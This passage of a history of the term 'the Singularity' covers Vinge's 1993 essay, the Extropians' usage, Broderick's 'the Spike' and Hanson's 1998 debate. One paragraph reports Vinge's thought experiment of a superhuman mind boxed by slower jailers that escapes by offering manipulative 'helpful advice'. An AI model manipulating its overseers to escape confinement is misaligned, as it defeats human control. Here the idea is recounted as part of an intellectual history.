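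The comparison does give a reason to be careful, because if people would find a belief attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity is poor evidence for it. Sandberg, who took the Singularity seriously, worried that the idea suited human minds too well. He complained that many discussions stopped at the claim that nothing could be known about the world after it, much as believers stop at the will of God. People can correct this fault in the discussions by continuing to ask questions.

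Tipler's theory failed because the expansion of the universe turned out to be accelerating, and McKenna's failed because a mathematician found a sign change in it that nobody could justify. Both theories were as religious as any in this history, but that isn't why they failed. Good's argument about machines that design better machines also needs to have its facts and reasoning checked.

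## How "the Singularity" spread, 1988 to 2000

By 1988 Vinge's word had been in print for five years, but few people outside science fiction had come across it. Vinge later wrote an essay that defined the word, and he let anyone copy the essay. The Extropians, a small movement of technological optimists, used the word so often among themselves that they no longer needed to explain it. By 2000 the Foresight Institute could put "Singularity" in the title of a conference.

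### The 1993 essay

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium held at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. A volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center organised it. Schilling (1992) advertised it in November 1992 on Usenet, the internet's network of discussion groups, in *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium*. According to the catalogue entry for the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the technology that people would need in space "over the next thousand years". Vinge, one of four keynote speakers, told the audience that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

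Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four ways the Singularity might happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on hardware's steady improvement over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

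Vinge's 1993 paper includes dates and a list of routes to the singularity, which his 1983 *Omni* piece did not. He first calls the event "a singularity", then notes in brackets that he will call it "the Singularity" for the rest of the paper. He also drops the comparison to a black hole and describes the event as the point at which people have to throw out their existing models and "a new reality rules".

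Vinge now puts much more weight on speed than he did in *Omni*. He argues that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run such trials faster still, and could create even more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. He calls this an "exponential runaway", using "exponential" in its everyday sense, because growth at shrinking intervals would be faster than exponential.

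Vinge gives two different accounts of the essence of the Singularity. Comparing himself with von Neumann, he writes, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." A few pages later he imagines a future in which hardware stops improving, no machine ever wakes up, and there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The first account is Superintelligence and the second is Verticality. He probably thought one would bring the other, so the difference hardly mattered to him. Superintelligence is the better guide to what he meant, because he later treated Verticality as only a plausible side effect.

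The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity comes from Vinge's argument with Drexler, who thought people could keep superhuman machines safely confined. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. One week for the jailers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. A prisoner who only thinks faster is weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would also be a different kind of mind. Vinge thought that most people who speculated about superintelligence were imagining the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

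Vinge describes that world a little, though two years later in *Wired* he would call it "completely unknowable". Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than people can speak, and they might copy parts of themselves and merge with others, until it was hard to say where one self ended. He thought competition made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, but that people could still influence how it began, since "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". He suggested more work on combining people with computers, which he called Intelligence Amplification, for example by letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to find a clearly safer route this way, but admitted that he had not.

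Other people at the symposium picked up the term at once. According to the notes in NASA's proceedings, the sculptor Rob Fisher discussed the "technological singularity event" with Vinge that same day. Moravec, another keynote speaker, had objected to the word in 1982. He led a workshop on what would happen to humanity once machines became more intelligent than people, perhaps between 2030 and 2050, and the note-taker added that Vinge had called this point a "Technological Singularity".

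In the panel discussion, Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that "design" was perhaps too strong a word. He said programmers could set up the parts, let them produce many partial solutions, and keep what worked without fully understanding the result, just as parents don't fully understand their children. This improves on Good's 1965 argument because it requires less of the designer. Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher who had been operating robots under the Antarctic ice, asked, if people were going to build machines that would put them out of business in fifty years, "is that where we want to be?"

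### Free to copy

Vinge put a notice at the top of the copy on his university web page that let anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, provided they kept the notice. Copies made on these terms included his name, his definition and his account of Ulam and Good. Later writers probably got much of what they knew about the idea's history from this article, including the doubtful claim that von Neumann used the word "singularity".

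NASA published the proceedings as Conference Publication 10129 and put the paper on its technical report server. American depository libraries, which keep government documents for the public, received the volume on microfiche.

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, gave the essay a wider audience. As guest editor of an issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, he asked Vinge for his current views on the singularity. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and later sent a revised version. The magazine published it as *Technological Singularity* in its Winter 1993 issue, where it filled eight pages. In his introduction, Brand wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, and that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

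The magazine version is a little shorter, and its notice allows only noncommercial copying. Both versions spread across the web under several titles. Moravec's site and a course page at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok had the magazine text. In 2009 a blogger reposted the original with Vinge's notice intact. Much later, the AI news site The Decoder published *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

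These copies show that the essay was easy to find, but not how many people read it in the 1990s. The later copies are better evidence that the essay had become famous than of how it became famous.

### The Extropians' dictionary

The Extropians used the word before the essay existed. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student, finished at Oxford in 1988 and founded the magazine *Extropy* in California with Tom Bell the same year. They called themselves Max More and Tom Morrow. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* describes the movement's outlook as libertarian transhumanism, which combined great hopes for technology with great distrust of government. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which absorbed the magazine a year later. The group was small, growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according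 to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement.

The Extropians enjoyed inventing words. The British newspaper The Observer (1995) described a "mini-dictionary" that included "smart-faced", for people who have taken mind-enhancing drugs together. "Disasterbation" meant idle fantasising about catastrophes, and the collective noun for Extropians was "a hubris".

"Singularity" was an unusual entry in this dictionary because the Extropians had not invented the word. They also gave it little prominence in the magazine. Reboil's *Extropy* lists about 175 items from nearly all seventeen issues, and only two have the word in their titles. One is an article on wormholes with "A Post-Singularity Phase Change" in its subtitle, and the other is an interview headed "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". Neither title explains the word, so the editors evidently expected readers to know it.

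The contents list also shows how close this readership was to the audience in Ohio. Moravec's contribution to the NASA proceedings, "Pigs in Cyberspace", also appeared in *Extropy* no. 10. J. Storrs Hall's "Utility Fog", about a substance made of tiny linked robots, was a poster paper at the symposium and later a two-part article in the magazine.

In his glossary of the movement's vocabulary, More (2001) defines the Singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously". He names nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading (the transfer of a mind into a computer) as the causes, and writes that, as a result, "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived".

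The Singularity entry was probably in the glossary by 1994. When More posted this third version to the email list on 23 December 2001, he said the compilation had first appeared almost ten years earlier and had last been properly updated in 1994. For the 2001 version he made only a quick edit and did not try to add even the obvious missing words. Most of the vocabulary came from *Extropy*, which ran columns of neologisms in issues 7, 8 and 9, so the entry could date from the early 1990s, before Vinge's essay.

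It is harder to say who wrote the sentence. The credit in square brackets is "Vernor Vinge, 1986", the year of *Marooned in Realtime*. For "posthuman", More credits the futurist FM-2030 with the term and himself with the definition, but he makes no such distinction here. The phrase "self-guided evolutionary development" is much closer to the Extropians' language than to Vinge's, so Vinge is probably credited only with the word, and More or a contributor to the magazine probably wrote the definition. The website Nanotechnology Now later published the sentence almost word for word and attributed it to Anders Sandberg. He kept a collection of such terms on his site, which may be where the editors found it. In July 1997, when someone planning a film story asked the list for a glossary of the singularity, Sandberg referred him to that collection.

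The definition contains Verticality and Unpredictability by Bostrom's test. AI is only one of several possible causes, and nanotechnology combined with better brain drugs could also satisfy the definition. Under this definition, the development is "ours" and we are guiding it, yet we cannot conceive where it goes. Moravec might have noticed that this is odd, since the people guiding it would presumably have some idea.

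### A singularity in the middle of an S

The Extropians' FAQ used the word differently, for the time when progress is fastest. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues start from the same feedback loop between population and technology as Kremer's model. They expect the resulting acceleration to end as engineers approach physical limits such as the speed of light, so progress must peak at some time before then. They call this peak a singular event because it will happen only once in human history.

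The simplest curve that behaves like this is the logistic:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

Here M is the limit and k is the growth rate at the start, when x is still small. Growth is fastest when x = M/2, halfway up an S-shaped curve. The curve is closest to a straight line there, and nothing becomes infinite or undefined. The largest annual increases in the world's population, of about 90 million people, came around 1990, and hardly anyone noticed the peak. A "singularity" of this kind doesn't involve superhuman minds and need not surprise anybody.

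The FAQ describes Vinge's Singularity differently, as a horizon beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future, and predicts that this horizon will recede as time passes. It recommends ten basic books, including *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, but none by Vinge. A newcomer who read them would have met Stiegler's version of the Singularity, a time when people cannot keep up.

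A second answer in the FAQ puts the "near edge" of the Singularity at about 2035. In the supporting calculation, the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 connections that fire up to 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits a second. An ordinary computer chip of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy a hundred computers. Together, those computers would fall short of the brain by a factor of about 50,000. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years, by 2030 rather than 2035. According to the same answer, the dates of important historical discoveries best fit a curve that reaches infinity in the near future, but this may be an illusion caused by how people choose the discoveries. The FAQ includes both this curve and one that levels off under the heading of the Singularity.

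On his own web page, *The Singularity* on the Transhuman Page, Sandberg noted that the FAQ used a different meaning and that there was "no clear definition". He quoted another glossary's joke that the Singularity is a black hole in the Extropian worldview that lets no light be shed on what lies beyond. The confusion doesn't seem to have slowed the word's spread. People who disagreed about the details could still discuss "the Singularity", and there were many such discussions on the list, including a long debate in 1998.

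### "Singularitarian"

By 1991 the word was familiar enough that people who believed in the concept had a name. Wikipedia (2011) credits Mark Plus, an Extropian, with defining "Singularitarian" that year as someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Plus was born Mark Potts. *Extropy* ran a column called "Weirdness Watch" by Mark E. Potts in its second issue and by "MP-Infinity" in its sixth, so he seems to have used "Infinity" before settling on "Plus".

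The date of 1991 rests on that one encyclopedia article, but it is plausible. More's glossary credits Plus with coining another word, "evoluture", in June 1991, so he was inventing words at the time. "Singularitarian" was hardly used after that. It was still missing from the glossary ten years later, when More mentioned it as an obvious omission.

By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who had joined the Extropians' list, had taken over the word "Singularitarian". In a passage reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he recalls that Plus "didn't do much with it", and that when he decided to build a movement he asked Plus for "ownership of the word and was granted it". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky redefined Singularitarians as partisans of the Singularity who work to bring it about, though he added that he had no particular authority to define the principles.

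"Singularitarian" did not keep the meaning Yudkowsky gave it. steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala report in *Singularitarianism* that people have since used the word without his principles, and that some apply it to anyone who predicts a Singularity, as Plus had done. Nobody can control how others use a word, and most people hear "-arian" as a sign of belief, even if someone defines the word differently.

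### Outside the group

The first sign that talk of the Singularity had begun to annoy people is from spring 1994. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an anonymous item in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* about people with an "illness" who talk excitedly about the "Singularity" and call it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics ("B-o-o-o-ring!") or genetic engineering ("Obsolete"). Readers would only get the joke if they had met such people, so science-fiction readers must have been using the word for some time.

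A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) promises that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire and lightning, whereas Vinge had called it a runaway beyond any hope of control. Gizmodo's *What is the singularity and will you live to see it* reports that MacLeod said he took the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" from a satirical essay in an early 1990s issue of *Extropy*, the Extropians' own magazine. If he remembered correctly, the joke was several years older than the 1998 novel that made it known.

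Danny Hillis used the word for a more general audience in "Close to the Singularity", his chapter in *The Third Culture* (1995), John Brockman's collection of scientists explaining their ideas to the public. Hillis had founded Thinking Machines, the supercomputer company that held the 1992 workshop Vinge cites in his essay. Like the glossary, he kept Unpredictability and left the cause open. He expected something incomprehensible to happen early in the twenty-first century, but he was not sure whether the cause would be intelligent machines or telecommunications that merged people into a single global organism.

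Yudkowsky put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in 1996, when he was a teenager. He asked what would happen if computing power doubled every two years and computers were doing the research. Each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The essay used Vinge's word for the mathematics of the "infinity point", a name that hardly anyone remembered.

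In July 2001 one contributor to the list wrote that "singularity" had first described a function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, "and then infinities again".

Despite this activity, the idea's audience remained small. In *What is the Singularity?*, John Smart (2001) estimated that "only a few tens of thousands of individuals" had been exposed to it, mostly through the web. Smart ran a website called Singularity Watch, so he had reason to hope for a larger number. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. If "exposed" means having once read the word, the figure must be much too low, because *Omni* sold several hundred thousand copies a month in 1983. It is more believable as a guess at how many people recognised the word and knew roughly what it meant.

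In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected ideas to spread faster and faster as the Singularity approached. He said that a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, and that it now took more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination. Smart's figure can be used to check this prediction, since Vinge's own term had been in print for eighteen years when Smart made his estimate.

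### Novel, essay and list

Free copying of Vinge's essay came too late to account for the word's first users, although it is the most obvious explanation for the word's success. Brand, More and the FAQ all connect the word with *Marooned in Realtime*, a novel that people had to buy or borrow, and Plus had his noun two years before the essay. The essay probably mattered more in the second half of the decade, when someone who saw the word on a web page could immediately read Vinge's own explanation. Even then, free text was not enough to establish a name. *Engines of Creation* was also free to read online by the late 1990s, but its phrase "assembler breakthrough" did not catch on.

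Vinge was known as the word's author and kept writing, which helped it spread. Solomonoff and McKenna also put their names to their terms, but Solomonoff hardly used "infinity point" after 1985. In the same year as the essay, Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. New readers kept coming to his work for other reasons and learning about the Singularity.

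The Extropians' part is easier to judge, because their glossary allows a rough comparison between words that had the same compiler and much the same readers. Several that the general public came to know, such as "meme", "cyberspace", "nanotechnology" and "future shock", came from outside the group and had already appeared in popular books. Few of the words the Extropians made up spread far, despite the group's support for coinages such as "extropiate", a drug that improves the mind. More removed some of them in 2001 because they "never caught on". The Extropians could keep a word in daily use among themselves but could rarely persuade anyone else to adopt it. "Singularity" already had readers elsewhere, and the Extropians gave it a place where people used it every week during years when it seldom appeared in print.

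The extropians may also look more important than they were, because they kept their records. Archives of their email list survive in searchable form. George Mason University's website preserved a selection from the 1998 debate, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, and a copy of the *Observer* story. *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) began an effort to save the magazine's back issues, and a reader who had scanned seven of them later reported that only the second issue was still missing. The Internet Archive received its scan of *Extropy* no. 10, with machine-readable text, on 24 December 2020.

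Nobody did as much for the science-fiction readers of the period, who talked at conventions and wrote in small magazines. Much of the dictionary's evidence for them comes from one volunteer, Malcolm Farmer, who sent in the Stiegler quotation and the *Science Fiction Eye* satire and suggested the passage from MacLeod. Without him, the dictionary would have no example between Vinge's 1983 column and 1997.

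## "The Spike" and the attempt to rename the Singularity, 1997 and 1998

On 1 December 1996 the Australian writer Damien Broderick told the Extropians' email list that he was halfway through a book about the Singularity and had a new name for it: "You heard it here first, folks: the Spike." He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had just remarked on the list that a snappy name helps an idea to spread. Broderick said he often used Vinge's term, but that his own was shorter and, he believed, easier for people who were not physicists or mathematicians. He added that he and his publisher hoped for a huge audience, so the new word might take off too.

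*The Spike* came out in 1997. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson organised a written discussion of Vinge's concept. Several participants suggested other names, and Vinge agreed that "singularity" had a serious weakness, but he and nearly everyone else kept using it.

### A line on a graph

*The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* appeared in Australia in 1997, and a revised edition with a different subtitle followed in the United States in 2001. The name comes from a graph of progress against time, on which the line stays near the bottom for most of history and then shoots upwards.

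In March 2002 somebody on the list asked Broderick why he didn't say "the singularity" like everyone else. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, replied that one syllable is easier to remember and repeat than five, and that "singularity" conveys nothing directly except to "math/physics nerds". He added that people can picture a spike, though he admitted that the picture "still needs some explaining". A review in *Artbyte* magazine, which appears on the US publisher's page for *The Spike*, does begin by explaining that the title refers to a line on a graph.

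Broderick also gave the best argument against his first reason. Science-fiction writers of the 1940s expected people to cook with "radar ovens", but people call them "microwave ovens". People also type on "word processors", which they could have called "screens".

Broderick regretted that a new name might seem disrespectful to Vinge, but his book gives Vinge plenty of credit. The part reprinted in Broderick (2001), *Excerpts from The Spike*, begins with a talk Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge told the audience that some fans of the Singularity had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact date was 13 May. Broderick uses both names, at one point writing "of the Singularity, of the Spike" as if readers might know either.

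The book also quotes what Vinge told Broderick about the word, in a passage Broderick posted to the list in July 2001. Vinge had meant "a place where a model of physical reality fails", and said, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." A vertical asymptote is a vertical line that a curve approaches as it goes to infinity. Broderick commented that enthusiasts, including himself, were taking the idea much further than Vinge did.

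### What the picture shows

Whether a graph has a spike depends on what its author plots. One of Broderick's examples is the largest known prime number. The record was a prime of 909,525 digits in January 1998 and one of just over two million digits by June 1999. The number of digits had a little more than doubled in sixteen months, while the prime itself had grown as much as if it had doubled every eleven seconds. A graph of the record primes themselves is therefore an almost vertical line, and a graph of their digit counts is a steep curve. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the digit counts since 1951 lie close to a straight line.

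An exponential curve can look like a spike, but it can't show when the spike begins, because the bend always appears near the right-hand edge of the graph. If something doubles every year and we plot it for ten years, the line stays near the bottom until about the seventh year. If we plot it for twenty, the line stays there until about the seventeenth, and the value in the seventh year is indistinguishable from zero.

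Broderick called extending a current curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith", and invented a "bogosity" scale from 0 to 10, on which the Flat Earth theory scored 10 and evolution 0. He gave the supposed curve of scientific progress towards the Singularity a provisional 5. He was more confident about the primes, and reported a nearly 80% chance that somebody would find one of three million digits by November 2001. Somebody found one of four million digits that month. Progress then slowed, and by October 2024 the record was about 41 million digits, a tenfold increase in 23 years, or one doubling every seven years.

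The picture shows only one of Bostrom's three claims, Verticality. Its axes are time and "progress", and neither has anything to do with minds. Broderick also meant the name to cover Unpredictability. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) described it as a "media-memorable synonym" for Vinge's term, and said the key idea was that exponential change creates a wall or horizon beyond which people cannot usefully speculate. A steep line doesn't convey this, so the book's first subtitle needed the word "unimaginable".

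Broderick was writing to correct a misunderstanding. A list member called Dan, probably Daniel Clemmensen, whose forecasts Broderick discusses in the US edition, had begun to use "spike" for a Singularity that happens almost instantly and "swell" for one that is fast by historical standards but not instantaneous. Broderick was "a bit worried" by this, because he did not expect the change to happen overnight or even within a year. But Dan's reading was a natural one, since the obvious way for spikes to differ is in steepness. Within about a year of the book's publication, its new name for the Singularity was already coming to mean only the near-instant version.

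Another difficulty is that, in everyday use, a spike in something like a patient's temperature or the price of oil is usually followed by a fall. But Broderick wrote that people can never reach the top of his curve, let alone "slide despairingly back to the base".

### Thirteen comments

Hanson was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and a regular on the Extropians' list. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* says that the idea had been the subject of thousands of conversations, which rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998) announced the plan to the list on 17 August and set a limit of 1,500 words per commenter. Vinge would answer the comments, and then anyone on the list could join in for two weeks. This open discussion ran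 from 6 to 20 September.

Hanson counted himself among the 34, so he had written to 33 others. They included Good, Drexler, Moravec and Tipler, who had each coined a name for the prospect or used someone else's. Minsky and Dyson were also on the list, but Solomonoff was not. None of these six recipients sent a comment. The thirteen people who did were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky.

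Most participants in the discussion were the kind of people who already read the list. Their views are therefore good evidence of what regular users of the word thought of it, but not of what scientists in general thought. Several of these regular users were unhappy with the word.

### The names on offer

McCluskey made the one direct proposal to rename the idea, in a text of only a few sentences. He thought the Singularity was useful for jolting ordinary people out of assuming that the future is a straight line and getting them to expect an S-shaped curve. But he thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with "apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a square wave, which jumps from one flat level to another and leaves no period of change to plan for. He hoped it was not too late for a name "less prone to produce silly interpretations", and suggested "the transcendence" or "the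 transcension".

Both words come from the Latin for climbing over or beyond. They suit Superintelligence, since minds that pass beyond the human have transcended it, and they don't suggest speed. It is less clear that they would have cured apocalyptic thinking, which was McCluskey's aim. "Transcension" was also the label for the most apocalyptic of the three senses of "singularity" that Sandberg had distinguished, as Broderick reported in the same set of comments.

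Chislenko, who was designing an economy of software agents, preferred "Concept Horizon". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". He no longer expected a single event after which development would speed up infinitely or break. He argued that people always watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They had worried first about population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and now they watched computer memory and speed. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

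During the open debate, Vinge answered the case for "horizon" in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He agreed that someone who becomes greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, and that the word usefully implies continuing change. But he thought it sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, which people had crossed without becoming anything else. He also objected that it implies the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. When a four-cell embryo grows into a child, one could call the child merely an enhanced embryo, but Vinge did not think "horizon" described so large a change well.

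This objection applies to Chislenko's metaphor even though he agreed with Vinge about the traveller. He advised anyone frightened by the coming changes to "junk the outdated concept of static identity" and think of themselves as a process, but his metaphor suggests a lasting self.

Near the end of his comment, More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He expected progress to accelerate more than people were used to, but never to come close to vertical. Although he capitalised "Surge" like a name, it described a rival forecast, so adopting it as the new name for Vinge's event would have meant agreeing that the event would not happen.

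"The Vastening" was Porter's word, though it does not appear in his own comment and Broderick mentions it only in passing. It stood for the wildest possibilities, such as creating new universes and rewriting the laws of physics. As a general name, it would have excluded anyone who expected superhuman minds to be bound by known physics. The community was still far from agreeing on one name, and Porter's actual contribution was to propose a table of its disagreements. The table would have an axis for every disputed question, so that each cell would be a possible future and every empty cell would be a future nobody had thought about yet.

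### Sandberg's three senses

Sandberg's list of senses of "Singularity" helps explain why the proposals differed so much. The *Transcension* is humanity's change into something completely different and unknowable, through enhancement or uploading. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment of fastest progress, as in the Extropians' FAQ. The *Prediction Horizon*, or Wall, is the date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what is happening.

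These are three different events, and they could happen centuries apart. Progress might reach its inflexion point this century and slow down without any mind ever exceeding ours. The prediction horizon moves forward as people learn more, so it might always stay about forty years ahead. Change slows down after an inflexion point, while the other two senses allow it to keep speeding up.

People living through the early part of an S-curve cannot easily tell that it is one. In the logistic equation given earlier, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − x/M). When x reaches a tenth of its limit M, this rate is still 90% of its original value, and someone fitting a curve to the data would probably choose an exponential. So a graph like Broderick's could show either the start of Vinge's Singularity or the approach to the Extropian FAQ's peak.

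McCluskey's names fit the Transcension and Chislenko's fits the Prediction Horizon. Nobody offered a new name for the Inflexion Point. Sandberg later moved away from the three-way division. His list in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) still includes the prediction horizon and the inflexion point, but its nearest equivalent to the Transcension is "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation in which posthumans or machines might succeed humanity. He cites Teilhard, among others, for this idea.

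### Objections to the word and to the forecast

The thirteen comments can be sorted by whether their complaints would still apply if everyone had agreed to say "transcendence" instead. Most of More's and Hanson's complaints would, but McCluskey's was entirely about the word "Singularity".

Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made an objection that seems to be about the forecast but mostly concerns the word. "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term," he wrote, meaning that nothing works perfectly and something always gets in the way. This is correct, and easy to show with the hyperbola from the beginning of this history, which started at 1, grew at 2% a year and became infinite in year 50. Add some resistance that increases with size:

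dx/dt = 0.02x²(1 − x/100)

Now x can never exceed 100, but its rise is almost as dramatic. It still reaches 8 just before year 45, 50 in year 51 and 99 in year 54, and then stays almost level. On a graph covering ten thousand years, this S-curve would look exactly like McCluskey's square wave. Benford had refuted "singularity" in its literal sense of growth to infinity, but somebody living in year 50 would hardly notice the difference.

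More doubted two assumptions in Vinge's forecast. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly once machines reached the human level. Vinge had found that most people took this step for granted and doubted instead that machines would reach the human level, which More did not doubt. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human scientists have not yet managed to make anyone much smarter. The second assumption was that superhuman minds would transform the world within weeks. More thought they would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity.

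Hanson attacked the reasoning behind the predicted speed of self-improvement. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer whose job is to make himself 1% smarter, and who works faster after each improvement. If the first improvement takes a year, the next takes 1/1.01 of a year, and an infinite series of them takes 101 years in total. This assumes that the task is always equally hard. If each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, every one takes a year and intelligence grows by 1% a year forever. If each is 2% harder, the improvements come more and more slowly.

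Hanson thought improvements would probably get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at about the same pace because they had become harder to design. Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from faster growth. If an economy growing at 3% a year suddenly becomes twice as productive, it is twice as large from then on, but it still grows at 3%.

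These are strong arguments against assuming an explosion, but they leave open how much harder each step becomes, which nobody in the discussion could measure. They have nothing to do with what to call the Singularity. Hanson was the most persistent critic of the concept, but he never proposed another name.

### "Unknowable"

Some people also wanted Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable. Sandberg complained that such talk ends discussion, as an appeal to God's will does, and several others agreed. Bostrom thought that making unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity created a "mental block". Hanson used the same phrase. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans "regularly rebuke others" for trying to analyse what would come after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

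Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this. In August 1997 he told the list that Sandberg had been right that the idea of the Singularity could make people passive, and asked how to present it so that this would not happen again. Sandberg suggested encouraging active optimism, the belief that "we can make things better", rather than passive optimism, the belief that things will get better anyway. He did not suggest a different name.

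Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, thought people were confusing uncertainty with unpredictability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could say it was very likely. A future is unpredictable in the strong sense only if we have no reason to think any outcome likelier than another. People can also discover limits on all future technology. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts available since the 1920s, that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. That limit would apply to a superintelligence too, though Nielsen was less sure that anyone could forecast a superintelligence's politics.

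Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a creature with general language can understand much about other minds, including more capable ones. Finney (1998) noted that butterflies do not understand people but have a workable model of us as large animals to avoid, and that lice and cockroaches have done well out of living with us. If people are to posthumans as insects are to people, we might still be able to predict the few things about them that matter to our survival.

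Finney's argument is more modest than Hanson's and harder to reject, but it may not be much comfort, since the insects' model does not include insecticide.

### What Vinge conceded

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted he had no "killer argument" for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by everything going on underneath.

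Hanson had asked him to rebuke his fans, but he did not quite do so. He said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it.

Vinge agreed with McCluskey that the greatest weakness of the tag "singularity" was probably its implication that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He told Benford the same thing. He liked "the transcendence" but did not say he would use it. That name avoided the implication of infinity, though he thought its greatest weakness was perhaps that people sometimes associate it with religious transformation.

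In his answer to Broderick, he said he had wanted "singularity" to convey Sandberg's wall, or prediction horizon, and his usual comparison with physics and mathematics. In those fields, a singularity is a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description.

The boiling point of water is an ordinary example of such a place. Someone who had measured how water expands between 20 and 90 degrees could predict its volume at 95 very well, but would be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand at 105. Nothing becomes infinite, and steam follows laws of its own, but those laws can't be extrapolated from the earlier measurements. This is a sensible meaning for "singularity", but most people with some mathematics think of something else when they hear the word, and it means nothing to people with none, which was Broderick's complaint.

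Vinge could have accepted a new name without weakening his argument much, because neither of his two points requires an infinity, or even great speed. But "transcendence" would have drawn attention to what the new minds become, and Vinge also cared about what happens to everyone else's forecasts. None of the other suggestions covered both. He was still using "Technological Singularity" in 2005, when his talk for Accelerating Change included a slide explaining why.

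### Whose Singularity it was

Hanson had tried to keep the discussion on Vinge's version, but by 11 September he could see that he was failing. He told the list that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky saw no problem with this. He wrote that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so somebody had to fill it in with a specific model, and that he had one. Hanson replied that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people".

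In his next message, Yudkowsky addressed the underlying disagreement. He wrote that Hanson treated the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself saw it as a real event that happens to a civilisation, so ideas about it mattered only if they were accurate. Hanson could ask about Vinge's Singularity if he liked, but "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." Vinge, he added, was "the person who noticed it", not its inventor.

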